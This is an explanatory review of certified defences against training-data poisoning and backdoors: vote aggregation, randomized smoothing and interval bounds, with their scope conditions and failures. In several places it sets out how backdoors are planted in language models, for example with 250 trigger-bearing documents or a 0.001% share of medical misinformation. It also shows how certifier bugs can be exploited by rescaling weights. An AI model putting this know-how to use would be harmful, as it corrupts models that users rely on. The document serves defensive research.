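# Data poisoning certificates with narrow threat models: real assurance or false confidence?

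## What a poisoning certificate proves and how one is computed

Machine learning models get their behaviour from training data, and the data behind most large models comes from sources nobody fully controls, such as the public web, user submissions and outside contractors. Data poisoning means changing training data to change how the trained model behaves. A poisoning certificate is a proof that none of a stated set of changes to the training data can alter a stated property of the model's output. Usually the property is only the model's answer to one particular input.

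People accept the proofs but disagree about what to conclude from them when real attackers can act outside the stated set. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that the term "guarantee" may give users a false sense of security. Others value these proofs as the only protection that also holds against attacks nobody has invented yet.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning can take very little data. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a large text collection used to train language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens (word fragments) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but scored as well as clean models on the usual open medical benchmarks.

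A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 such documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally without it; 100 documents were not enough. The attack was no weaker in the largest models, even though they were trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

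*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes backdoors from untargeted attacks, which reduce the model's overall performance, and from targeted attacks, which cause errors on chosen inputs without affecting the rest.

Most defences are filters or training methods that worked against the attacks their designers tried. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) observe in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that strong attackers who adapt to such a defence often break it. A certificate is an attempt to escape this cycle of defence and attack by covering every attack in the stated set.

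### The definition

Write D for the training set, x for an input, and A(D, x) for the answer that the model gives to x after training on D. Write T(D) for the set of datasets that the attacker could turn D into. A certificate for x is then a proof that

A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every D′ in T(D).

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) uses a version of this definition in which the attacker may alter x as well as D.

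T(D) encodes most of what the proof assumes about the attacker. The threat model states what the attacker can change, how much, and for what purpose. The budget is the largest number of training examples the attacker is assumed to change.

Researchers define the set differently, so a budget of ten can allow quite different attacks in different papers. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, count insertions and deletions, so editing an example in place counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. Jia and colleagues count an insertion, a deletion or an edit as one change. Sosnin and colleagues consider two attackers: one who alters the features and labels of a limited number of examples by limited amounts, and a stronger one who adds or removes a limited number of examples. Rose and Oprea limit the number of corrupted examples, how far each one's features and label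 may move, with a separate limit for each, and how far the test input may move, but they allow no insertions or deletions.

Backdoors need extra care because the attacker also puts the trigger into the test input. In *RAB*, Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020) compare the predictions of two models on the same triggered input, one trained on the backdoored data and one on clean data. If the predictions match, the planted data did not change the result, though the trigger might still fool both models. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) state explicitly that the voting certificate described below covers backdoors on the assumption that the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data.

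The definition also covers only whether the answer changes, not whether it is right. As Rosenfeld (2020) writes in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways." His example is a loan or parole decision, where the aim is to rule out that somebody tampered with the data to force a particular outcome. An older kind of certified defence bounds a model's average performance over a whole test distribution, and that bound can hold even if an attacker changes the answer in a particular case.

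The definition covers changes an attacker could make to D, but a defender who fears poisoning may have only the poisoned version. The certificate still works with Levine and Feizi's measure of changes, because the number of insertions and deletions between two datasets is the same in both directions. The defender computes the certificate on the available data and concludes that any original dataset within the budget would have led to the same answer.

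### Partition aggregation: a certificate from counting votes

Partition aggregation gives the easiest certificate to understand. The defender splits the training data into m separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote.

A fixed rule assigns each example to a part. Levine and Feizi use a hash function, which is a deterministic function that turns an example into a whole number. For images, they add up the pixel values. They divide this number by m, and the remainder determines the part. The rule must depend only on the example itself. If the defender instead assigned examples to the parts in rotation, an attacker who inserted one example at the start would shift every later example into a different part, which could spoil all m models. With the hash, the same insertion changes only one part.

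Training must also be repeatable, so that an untouched part always yields the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part before training and set the random seed in advance.

If an attacker inserts or deletes one example, only one part changes, so at most one model and one vote change. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After k insertions or deletions, the lead has shrunk by at most 2k, so an answer that leads by at least 2k + 1 votes still wins.

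Levine and Feizi's theorem has one more detail, for ties. The number of changes that the vote certainly survives is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where n₁ is the number of votes for the leading answer, n₂ is the number for its closest rival, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 1 if the tie-breaking rule would favour the rival and 0 if it would favour the leader. It matters only for even leads, because a lead of exactly 2k can end in a tie after k changes.

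Suppose an image classifier has three possible answers and its 50 models, one for each part of the training data, vote 35, 12 and 3. The top answer leads by 23 votes, which is 2 × 11 + 1.

| Inserted or deleted examples | Leading answer | Runner-up | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| 11, worst case | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| 12, worst case | 23 | 24 | 3 |

The answer survives any 11 changes but can fail at 12. To cause the failure in the last row, an attacker has to make the 12 changes in 12 different parts, all among the 35 whose models voted for the leader, and each change has to switch its model's vote to the runner-up. A second change in the same part adds nothing. An edit counts as a deletion plus an insertion, possibly in two different parts, so the guarantee against 11 changes covers only five edited examples.

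The number of parts limits how many changes a proof can cover. Even if all 50 models agree, 26 switched votes can change the result, so no input can have a proof for more than 25 changes. Covering more changes requires more parts, which leaves each model less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's individual models averaged 56% accuracy with 50 parts and 23% with 1,000.

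### Certified radius and certified accuracy

The certified radius of an input is the largest budget for which the proof holds. In the example it is 11. The radius can differ between inputs even when the models are the same. The 50 models may split their votes 25, 24 and 1 on the next image, which would make its certified radius zero.

A radius is a single number, so it describes one limit on the attacker with the others held fixed. Rose and Oprea prefer to map the whole region of limits under which an answer holds, because tightening one limit, such as how far each example may move, can allow a looser limit on another, such as how many examples the attacker corrupts.

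To describe a whole model, researchers report its certified accuracy at a given budget, which is the share of test inputs that the model answers correctly and whose certified radius is at least that budget. If a model gets 800 of 1,000 test images right, and 500 of those 800 have a radius of 11 or more, its certified accuracy at a budget of 11 is 50%. Certified accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at a budget of zero, and it can fall but not rise as the budget grows.

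The answer must be correct because a classifier that always returns the same class has a certificate for every input but is useless. Cullen and colleagues make this point about certificates in general.

Certified accuracy is pessimistic in that Levine and Feizi let the attacker make a different set of changes, up to the full budget, for each test input. A real attacker poisons the data once, and the 12 changes that would overturn the prediction for one image may not affect the prediction for another. The attacker might therefore be unable to overturn all the uncertified predictions together within the budget.

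### Sound methods and complete methods

A certification method is sound if it never certifies something false under its assumptions. It is complete if it can certify every case in which the property holds. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two. Existing methods that scale to larger models tend to be incomplete, so a defender learns very little from a missing certificate, because an attack may exist or the method may have been too crude to rule one out.

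Vote counting is sound but incomplete. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that it is incomplete because it treats the models as black boxes and assumes that a single flipped label can change any model's vote. Suppose the defender inspects the models and establishes that each of the 50 needs at least three flipped labels before its vote changes. The attacker still has to change twelve votes, which now takes at least 36 flips, so the same split of 35, 12 and 3 tolerates at least 35 flips, where the plain count gave 11. In practice, the number of flips needed differs from model to model. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that finding the attack with the fewest flips is then a version of the knapsack problem, which they can solve in polynomial time. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this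 knowledge of the models tolerated up to 26.5% more label flips in the median than 1,000 parts without it.

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, get a somewhat tighter certificate without analysing the models' internals. They split the data into smaller pieces and use each piece to train several models. One poisoned example can then affect several models out of a larger total, but the defender knows how those models currently vote, and any that already vote for the rival class cannot give it more votes.

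Complete methods exist so far only for restricted cases. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues write the attacker's choices, every training step and the final evaluation into one optimisation problem. Its exact solution is the worst possible attack, and if that attack fails, the certificate holds. Such problems are NP-hard in general, and the team achieved exact certification for small linear models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues get an exact answer for label flips in polynomial time by working with an idealised neural network of infinite width, whose training is simpler to describe mathematically.

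### Randomized smoothing over training sets

Randomized smoothing uses randomness in place of the fixed split. Researchers first used it to protect an already trained model against small changes to its inputs. They add random noise to the input many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends this to poisoning by treating training and prediction together as one function, with the training set among its inputs. The defender now adds the noise to the training set and trains a new model on each noisy copy. Weber and colleagues add noise to the features of every training example, and their certificate holds as long as the combined size of the backdoor patterns (the square root of the sum of their squared lengths) stays below a radius R. Jia and colleagues instead train each model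 on a random subsample, without noise, and their proof closely resembles the vote count. If the attacker edits k of n examples, a random subsample of s examples misses all of them with probability (1 − k/n)^s. The models vote as before, so the poison can shift at most a fraction q = 1 − (1 − k/n)^s of the vote, and the prediction cannot change if the lead is larger than 2q. With 60,000 training examples, subsamples of 100 and a lead of 85 percentage points, the certificate covers up to 331 edited examples. Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger number without assuming something about how the individual models learn.

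Nobody can train a model on every possible subsample, so the defender trains models on some of them and estimates the vote shares. The certificate then holds only with a stated level of confidence. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and allowed an error probability of 0.1%. Wang, Levine and Feizi object that such errors add up as a deployed system handles more inputs. Rosenfeld avoids sampling in one special case, linear classifiers trained on features learned beforehand, where a formula bounds the effect of random label noise and the certificate holds with certainty.

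### Bounding every set of parameters that training could reach

The remaining family uses no vote and leaves the training procedure mostly unchanged. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues follow an ordinary training run and keep, for each parameter of the model, an interval that contains every value the parameter could have reached under any allowed poisoning. Suppose a parameter starts at exactly 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the allowed poisoned versions of the first batch could produce any gradient between −2 and 1. After one step the parameter lies between −0.1 and 0.2. The next step has to allow for every poisoned version of the next batch at every point in that interval, and so on to the end of training. The defender then looks for the worst behaviour that any parameters inside the final intervals could produce. No permitted attack can do worse, because every model it could create lies inside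 those intervals. The same intervals can be used to certify a single answer or to bound lost accuracy or how often a backdoor succeeds. If the attacker may insert arbitrary examples, the defender has to clip the gradients, which caps the influence of each example, because the intervals would otherwise have no limit.

The method is sound, but its bounds can be very loose. At each step, the calculation picks the most damaging examples separately for every parameter, although one attack could hardly be the worst for all of them at once. The excess carries over into the next step, and after enough steps the intervals may be too wide to certify anything. If they stay narrow enough, the certificate holds for the particular starting parameters and data order of that training run.

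## The conditions under which a certificate applies

Every certificate is a conditional statement that the model's answer will stay the same if the attacker, the training run and the deployed model are as the proof describes them. A scope condition is anything that must be true for the "if" part to hold. When one fails, the theorem usually remains true, but the defender can no longer rely on its conclusion. For example, if a certificate covers up to 11 changes and an attacker makes 12, the answer may stay the same, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

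In worse failures, the certificate is true but applies to a model or answer other than the one the defender cares about, or it is false because of a mistake in the certifying software.

### The kind of change

Rose and Oprea's proof assumes that the attacker replaces examples without inserting or deleting any. They pair each random subsample of the original data with the subsample at the same positions in the altered data and bound the difference between the two. The pairing works only if both datasets have the same length. If the attacker adds even one web page to the training data, the pairing fails and the certificate no longer applies. This matters for web data because almost anybody can publish a new page, but few people can edit somebody else's.

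A defender who does not know which kind of change to expect can use Levine and Feizi's certificate, which covers insertions, deletions and replacements, counting each replacement as two changes.

Limits on the size of each change are harder to justify. On MNIST, Rose and Oprea's certificate covers considerably more poisoned examples if the attacker can move each image by a distance of at most 1 than if it can be changed arbitrarily, but most of that advantage is gone at a distance of 2. A defender can seldom check such a limit, because measuring how far an image has moved requires the original image. It seems better to assume no limit unless there is a specific reason to believe in a tight one.

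Restricting the attacker to flipping labels enlarges the certificate much more. In Levine and Feizi's second method, which assumes this restriction, each model in the vote learns from all the images but sees labels only for its own part of the data. With CIFAR-10 split into 1,000 parts, the median certificate covered 392 flipped labels, whereas the best median for their general method was nine insertions or deletions. However, every image now influences every model, so an attacker who alters a single image could in principle affect all 1,000 votes. Assuming that attackers can only flip labels is reasonable if a company hires strangers to label its own photographs, but not if strangers supply the photographs.

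The defender can ensure that some conditions hold. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues allow an attacker to substitute "arbitrary" examples, but their optimisation problem requires an upper and lower bound on every feature. The defender can guarantee these bounds by clipping the data to them before training.

### The budget and the attacker's reach

Nobody can tell from a dataset how many of its examples an attacker controls, so the budget is always a guess, and the certificate does not show when that guess is wrong. Suppose an attacker has already poisoned 45 of the 50 parts when the defender counts the votes, and the 45 models trained on them all vote for the attacker's answer. The lead is then at least 40 votes and the certified radius at least 19. The certificate is true, because any dataset within 19 changes of the poisoned one gives the same answer, but the clean dataset is more than 19 changes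 away.

Wang and Feizi measured the effect of poisoning beyond the certified budget. They used 1.28 million ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. To plant a backdoor, they put a black square of 16 by 16 pixels in the centre of some training images and labelled them as a target class. They then put the square on all the validation images and counted how many the model assigned to that class. With a vote of 16 models, a certificate can cover at most eight insertions or deletions.

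| Poisoned images | Attack success, single model | Attack success, vote of 16 models |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
| 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The vote still helped against 32 poisoned images but barely helped against 1,281. With a single-pixel trigger, however, 1,281 poisoned images gave the attacker a success rate of 67.4% against the single model and 0.35% against the vote. So protection often extends beyond the budget, but how far depends on the attack, and a defender can find out only by testing attacks one at a time.

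Whether a certificate applies also depends on what its budget counts. These budgets count training examples, so a single contributor who supplies 300 examples can exceed a budget of 250.

The certificate does not depend on secrecy. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture, the starting parameters and the data order, and who can change objectives during training. But they explicitly assume that this attacker can influence training only through the permitted changes to the data. The proof therefore does not cover someone who edits the training script or the finished model's parameters, even if they never touch a training example.

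### What the proof holds fixed

The other assumption Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues state is that the starting parameters and data order are fixed. Their guarantee therefore applies to one random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They note that earlier certificates based on bounding the training process rely on the same assumption. If a team certifies one run, then retrains with another seed and deploys the second model, the certificate covers only the first model.

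The remedy is to certify the new run as well, which can take a lot of computation. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues tested their exact method on single linear layers with between 80 and 320 training examples. On one synthetic dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove the exact worst case within an hour only for attacks that flipped up to five labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid bound.

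These certificates also assume that each poisoned example takes the original's position in the sequence of training batches. They therefore don't cover an attacker who leaves every example intact but changes the order in which the model is trained on them.

Partition aggregation needs repeatable training. If training gives slightly different models each time, votes from untouched parts can change too, and the proof no longer limits the number of changed votes. Setting the random seed may not prevent this. As *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains, computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Two machines that add in different orders could therefore train different models from the same data and seed.

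Shared preprocessing can break the separation between parts. Levine and Feizi found that the training code they had adopted scaled images with constants calculated from the whole training set, so one poisoned image could affect every model. They recalculated the constants separately for each part.

The proof may also concern an idealised model. The infinitely wide network that Mohgaonkar and colleagues certify is equivalent, when trained in a certain way, to a support vector machine, a classifier that is much easier to analyse. The certificate holds if the defender deploys that support vector machine, but an ordinary network of finite width is a different model, and the certificate does not establish how closely the two agree. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues make the same point about an earlier certificate for graph neural networks, which is exact only in the limit of infinite width.

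### Components that the proof takes on trust

Developers often take a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means adapting it to a task with a smaller dataset. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, certify the fine-tuning stage. In one experiment, they split 50,000 examples of a language model calling software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each part. The copies then voted on which tool to call. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 fine-tuning examples to force a different valid tool call, which is about the most that a vote of 500 models can guarantee.

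All 500 copies share the same base model, though, so a change to its training data affects every copy. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors during pretraining with 250 documents, which would count as zero changes under this certificate.

If the base model is poisoned, the certificate is still true but not very helpful. It still guarantees that no set of fewer than 249 changes to the fine-tuning data could have forced a different tool call. But if the poisoned base model leads every copy to prefer the attacker's tool, the vote is nearly unanimous and the attacker's choice gets a large certified radius.

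The base model also accounts for much of the tested behaviour. It picked the right tool in 40% of the tests without any fine-tuning, while the vote among fine-tuned models reached 67%. To extend the certificate to pretraining, the defender would have to pretrain a separate base model for each part, using a five-hundredth of the text.

Rosenfeld's certificate against label flips also relies on features learned beforehand, and he gives two ways to obtain them. The defender can take them from a model trained on other data, but then has to trust that data. Or the defender can learn them from the same training inputs without using the labels, which is safe only if the attacker cannot change the inputs.

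### The input

A certified radius applies to only one input. If a defender certifies a model's prediction on a photograph of a stop sign, the certificate does not cover the same photograph with a sticker on the sign, which is the input a backdoor attacker will present.

One solution is to certify each input when it arrives. The 50 models can vote on any image, so the defender can count their votes on the photograph with the sticker included. If the radius is 11, no set of up to 11 insertions or deletions in the training data could have changed the answer to that image. Planted data within that limit therefore did not cause the answer, though the sticker itself might have. If the radius is zero, the defender learns nothing. This method works for triggers of any size, but each guarantee covers only one input and comes after the attacker has acted.

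Rose and Oprea limit how far an attacker may move the test input, and their certificate gives a guarantee in advance for every trigger within that distance. In a test on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, they allowed the attacker to poison 2% of the training images, moving each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of up to 1. More than 45% of test images were still correctly classified and certified. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white moves the image by a distance of 1. A visible patch would normally exceed that limit, and the certificate would then not apply to the patched image.

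In a language model, a certificate for one token applies only if the tokens before it are unchanged, because each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Ghitu and Wicker give the example of a laboratory instruction that begins with "Add" and goes on to specify 2.3 grams of a chemical. If the attacker can change "Add" to "Pipette", the certificate for the amount no longer applies, because the model is continuing a different text. Someone who certifies each token separately and then presents the whole sentence as certified may therefore be making a false claim. Ghitu and Wicker avoid this by giving a passage the smallest radius of any token in it. If four successive tokens have radii of 9, 7, 2 and 8, the passage has a radius of 2.

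### A stable answer and a correct answer

Even if every condition so far holds, an answer that the permitted changes would not have altered may still be wrong. Suppose 50 models vote on a photograph of a cat, and 40 vote for dog, 7 for cat and 3 for fox. The lead is 33 votes, so the radius is 16, and the answer would still be dog after any 16 insertions or deletions. A correct answer with the same lead would have the same radius.

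It is not rare for a certified prediction to be wrong. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi's vote of 50 models classified about 70% of test images correctly without any attack. The radius is calculated without the true label, so the same formula applies to the other 30%. Certified accuracy does use the true label and excludes stable errors, but it can be calculated only where the right answers are known, typically on a test set. In use, the defender sees a prediction and a radius. In the tool-calling experiment, the median radius was close to the maximum, yet about a third of the calls went to the wrong tool.

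Stability is still worth having where the main worry is manipulation, as in Rosenfeld's example of loan decisions. It addresses less of the risk in a medical model, where an accidental error harms a patient as much as a planted one.

For generated text, a stability certificate can also be too strict, because it treats any change of wording as a failure. Ghitu and Wicker compare two answers to a question about cleaning. One recommends bleach and water, and the other recommends bleach and ammonia, which together give off a toxic gas. The answers also begin with different words, but that difference is harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore add a property they call validity, which holds if no permitted poisoning can make the model produce any output on a list of harmful ones.

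Validity is easier to certify than stability. In a test with 20 copies of a small model, each fine-tuned on a different part of a human-preference dataset, an attacker could make nine changes to the data. On average, only the first half a token of a response was certifiably stable, whereas the attacker could not be sure of forcing more than about the first nine tokens of a given harmful response. (The sampling settings differed slightly between the two measurements.) But someone has to list the harmful outputs beforehand, so an attacker who makes the model give the same dangerous advice in other words has not violated the certificate.

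### Sampling and software

The printed radius can also be larger than the theorem allows. With randomized smoothing, sampling error can cause this even if the code is correct. At Rose and Oprea's error probability of 0.1%, a system that certifies 10,000 inputs could issue up to ten unjustified certificates on average.

The code may not be perfect. The clearest evidence comes from certifiers against test-time attacks, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and makes a small change to the input of a finished model. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code of such a certifier by Leino and colleagues. It relies on a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the top answer's lead over a rival can shrink as the input moves. If the lead is m and the attacker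 can move the input by at most ε, the answer is safe when

m > L × ε

for every rival. With a lead of 3, an L of 5 and an ε of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5, so the answer is safe. If the program calculates too small an L, it certifies answers that an attacker can change.

Tobler and colleagues found that the program could underestimate L. To calculate L, it repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's weights and rescales the result to length 1. The programmers had added a billionth to the length to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with very small weights, that addition was large enough to shrink the result, and L with it. Tobler and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits that had no special training for robustness, and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the model's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier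 then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to any change of size 1.58. The team found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the certified images.

The program had two more flaws. If all the possible answers had equal scores, it certified the result against changes of any size, although an input with tied scores is about the least robust possible. An attacker who knows the model's weights can search for such inputs. The second flaw affected models with extremely small weights, for which rounding turned L into zero, so the program certified everything.

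Someone has to choose the weights or the input carefully to exploit any of the three flaws. The flaws made little difference on normally trained models. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. The replacement certified 95.74% of the test images for one normally trained model, compared with 95.76% for the original program, so the published results for such models were probably about right. The danger is greater for someone who downloads a model from a stranger and runs the certifier to check whether the model is robust.

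The original program's design can also make L too small, even without a bug. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of this kind of certifier, explains that the program's method of calculating L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. The replacement's method approaches it from above.

Even the verified replacement's proof covers only networks that calculate with exact numbers, and deployed networks round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026), by one of the replacement's three creators, tests whether this matters. For three normally trained models, Murray found no false certificates on ordinary test images at the usual distances. He then altered the digit model by adding a million to every neuron in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes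 almost cancel, but in practice the rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude. The altered model was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the model classified differently. For a CIFAR-10 model altered in the same way, he found 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. Murray then developed a method that allows for rounding and had a computer check its proof, but the Python program that implements the method is unverified.

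None of these experiments involved poisoned training data, so they bear on poisoning certificates only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for partition aggregation, because counting whole-number votes involves no rounding. Mistakes there are more likely to come from failing to keep the parts separate, as with the shared scaling constants. Methods that follow intervals through training are more exposed to rounding errors, since they have to round outwards at every step to remain sound. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues depend on a commercial solver, Gurobi, and treat a worst case as proven when the solver reaches its default tolerance.

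The table lists the main conditions, each with a paper that states or illustrates it.

| Condition | Example paper | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker makes only the permitted kind of change | Rose and Oprea: replacement, but no insertion or deletion | No conclusion, however few the changes |
| The changes stay within the budget | Wang and Feizi: attacks beyond the certified number | No conclusion; the answer may or may not survive |
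| The attacker acts only through the training data | Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues | No conclusion |
| The seed and data order are those in the proof | Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues | The certificate concerns a different training run |
| Each part trains separately and repeatably | Levine and Feizi | One change may affect many votes, so counting them proves nothing |
| The deployed model is the one in the proof | Mohgaonkar and colleagues: infinitely wide networks | The certificate concerns a different model |
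| The pretrained base model is free of poison | Ghitu and Wicker | The certificate still holds for the fine-tuning data, but may protect an answer that the attacker chose |
| The input is the certified one, or within a stated distance of it | Rose and Oprea: a limit on the size of the trigger | No conclusion about the altered input |
| The stable answer is also correct | Rosenfeld | The certificate holds, but for a wrong answer |
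| The estimated vote shares are accurate enough | Rose and Oprea: error probability of 0.1% | The certificate may be false |
| The certifying software is correct | Tobler and colleagues: test-time attacks | The certificate may be false |

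## The argument for a minimum guarantee, and how large that guarantee is

Despite all these conditions, a certificate offers a minimum guarantee of proven protection against every attack inside its threat model, known or unknown. Testing against known attacks cannot provide this guarantee because it cannot rule out new ones. Within the threat model, the defender no longer needs a new defence for each new attack.

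The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the guarantee is large enough to matter. The typical guarantee against attackers who can insert or delete any training examples has ranged from nine images in a training set of 50,000 to a little under 1% of a training set.

### What testing leaves open

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, give the basic reason to distrust tests. The number of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defence that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. A test can therefore only set an upper limit on robustness.

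"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" studied classifiers that discard training examples far from the centre of their class and learn from the rest. In one experiment, which involved telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the attacker could add poisoned examples numbering 30% of the clean ones. None of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%, and the calculated limit for any attack was 7%. This limit is approximate because it assumes that error on the training data is close to error on new data and that discarding outliers hardly affects the clean examples. Still, the limit shows that undiscovered attacks cannot be much worse than the known ones, which testing alone could not have established.

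Attackers can still get around the defence when the proof's assumptions don't hold, though. The 7% limit assumed that the defender knows the true centre of each class, but a real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may already contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues allowed for that, an attack of the same size got past the outlier filter and raised the error to 40%.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, make the fullest case for certificates, although they write only about test-time attacks. They describe a decade of "cat-and-mouse" between attackers and defenders, and they see certification as the way out. A model's measured accuracy under attack depends on when somebody measured it and which attacks they used. Certified accuracy does not. The same relationship holds for poisoning. For any budget k,

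certified accuracy at k ≤ accuracy under the worst attack of size k ≤ accuracy under any tested attack of size k.

A better attack can lower the number on the right but not the one on the left, so a defender who has both knows how far the right-hand number could still fall.

Mangal and colleagues also point out that a certifier can run while a system is in use, so the system can decline to answer or call in a person when the check fails. Ghitu and Wicker imagine this for an AI assistant about to transfer a client's money. The screen highlights each part of the instruction according to how many training examples an attacker would have had to change to alter it, and an employee checks the parts with low numbers by hand. No attack test could supply those numbers, because they apply to a single instruction that nobody had seen before.

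### Whether a narrow threat model is a minimal requirement

In most work on test-time attacks, the attacker can move an input by only a small distance ε. Critics object that real attackers have no reason to respect this limit. Mangal and colleagues reply that resistance to these small changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. A change too small for a person to notice should not change the model's answer, and a model that fails this test is flawed even if no one attacks it.

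Part of this carries over to poisoning. An attacker who can insert 250 documents can also insert just one, so a model that one document can corrupt is also vulnerable to that attacker. Robustness to the smaller attack is therefore necessary for robustness to the larger one, even if the smaller attack looks unrealistic.

However, the argument for a minimum guarantee works only if the real attacker can do everything the attacker in the proof can do. Somebody who publishes poisoned web pages can insert documents but cannot edit other people's. A model might be vulnerable to edits and still be safe from this attacker, so robustness to edits is not a minimal requirement in that setting. Likewise, robustness to flipped labels is not a minimal requirement when the labels come from a trusted source.

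The necessary property is also robustness, not the certificate. Most certification methods are incomplete, so a model can resist the attack and still lack a certificate. A buyer who refused every uncertified model would reject some robust ones.

The claim about what a good model should do is the hardest part to transfer. An invisible change to a photograph should not change a model's label from panda to gibbon, but changing a single training example sometimes should change a model's answer. If only one document in the training data gives the birthplace of a minor poet, a model that learns properly should give a different answer when that document names a different place. Insensitivity to a few examples is a reasonable minimum for questions on which the training data holds plenty of evidence, such as whether a photograph contains a stop sign, but not for rare facts.

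Mangal and colleagues think certification is most useful when developers train the model with it in mind, because certifying an ordinary model afterwards is slow and gives weak results. With poisoning, developers have even less choice, because they must split the data before training to be able to count votes. Splitting the data lowers accuracy whether or not anyone attacks.

### Certified radii for image classifiers

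Levine and Feizi's 2020 results are still a useful reference point because they give a median for each dataset, including a German collection of traffic signs with 43 classes. The median is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%, so at least half of test images are correctly classified and certified up to that number.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate | Share of training set |
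|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 0.75% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 0.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 0.010% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 0.051% |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 0.010% |

Editing an image in place counts as two changes, so the best MNIST certificate covers 254 edited images and the best CIFAR-10 certificate covers four.

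The two datasets are of similar size, but the MNIST guarantee is more than fifty times larger. The difference comes from how little data each model in the vote can manage with. A vote of m models can cover at most about m/2 changes, so the largest share of the training set that any certificate of this kind can cover is roughly

1 / (2 × number of examples in each part).

With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model learns from 20 images, and the limit is 2.5%. Individually, these models are wrong half the time, but their vote is 93.4% accurate. With 50 parts, each CIFAR-10 model learns from 1,000 images, and the limit is 0.05%. Splitting CIFAR-10 further raises the limit but makes the models so inaccurate that their votes scatter and the median falls. With 1,000 parts, the vote is right on only 44.5% of images, so there is no median.

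The loss of accuracy in these experiments is a bigger drawback than the extra computation. Levine and Feizi needed about 0.27 minutes on one GPU for each of the 3,000 MNIST models, or 13.5 hours in total, and developers can train the models at the same time. In their version for flipped labels, where every model learns from all the images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts was 90.9%. Some of that gain comes from a better training method, but 20 percentage points is a lot to give up for protection against nine images.

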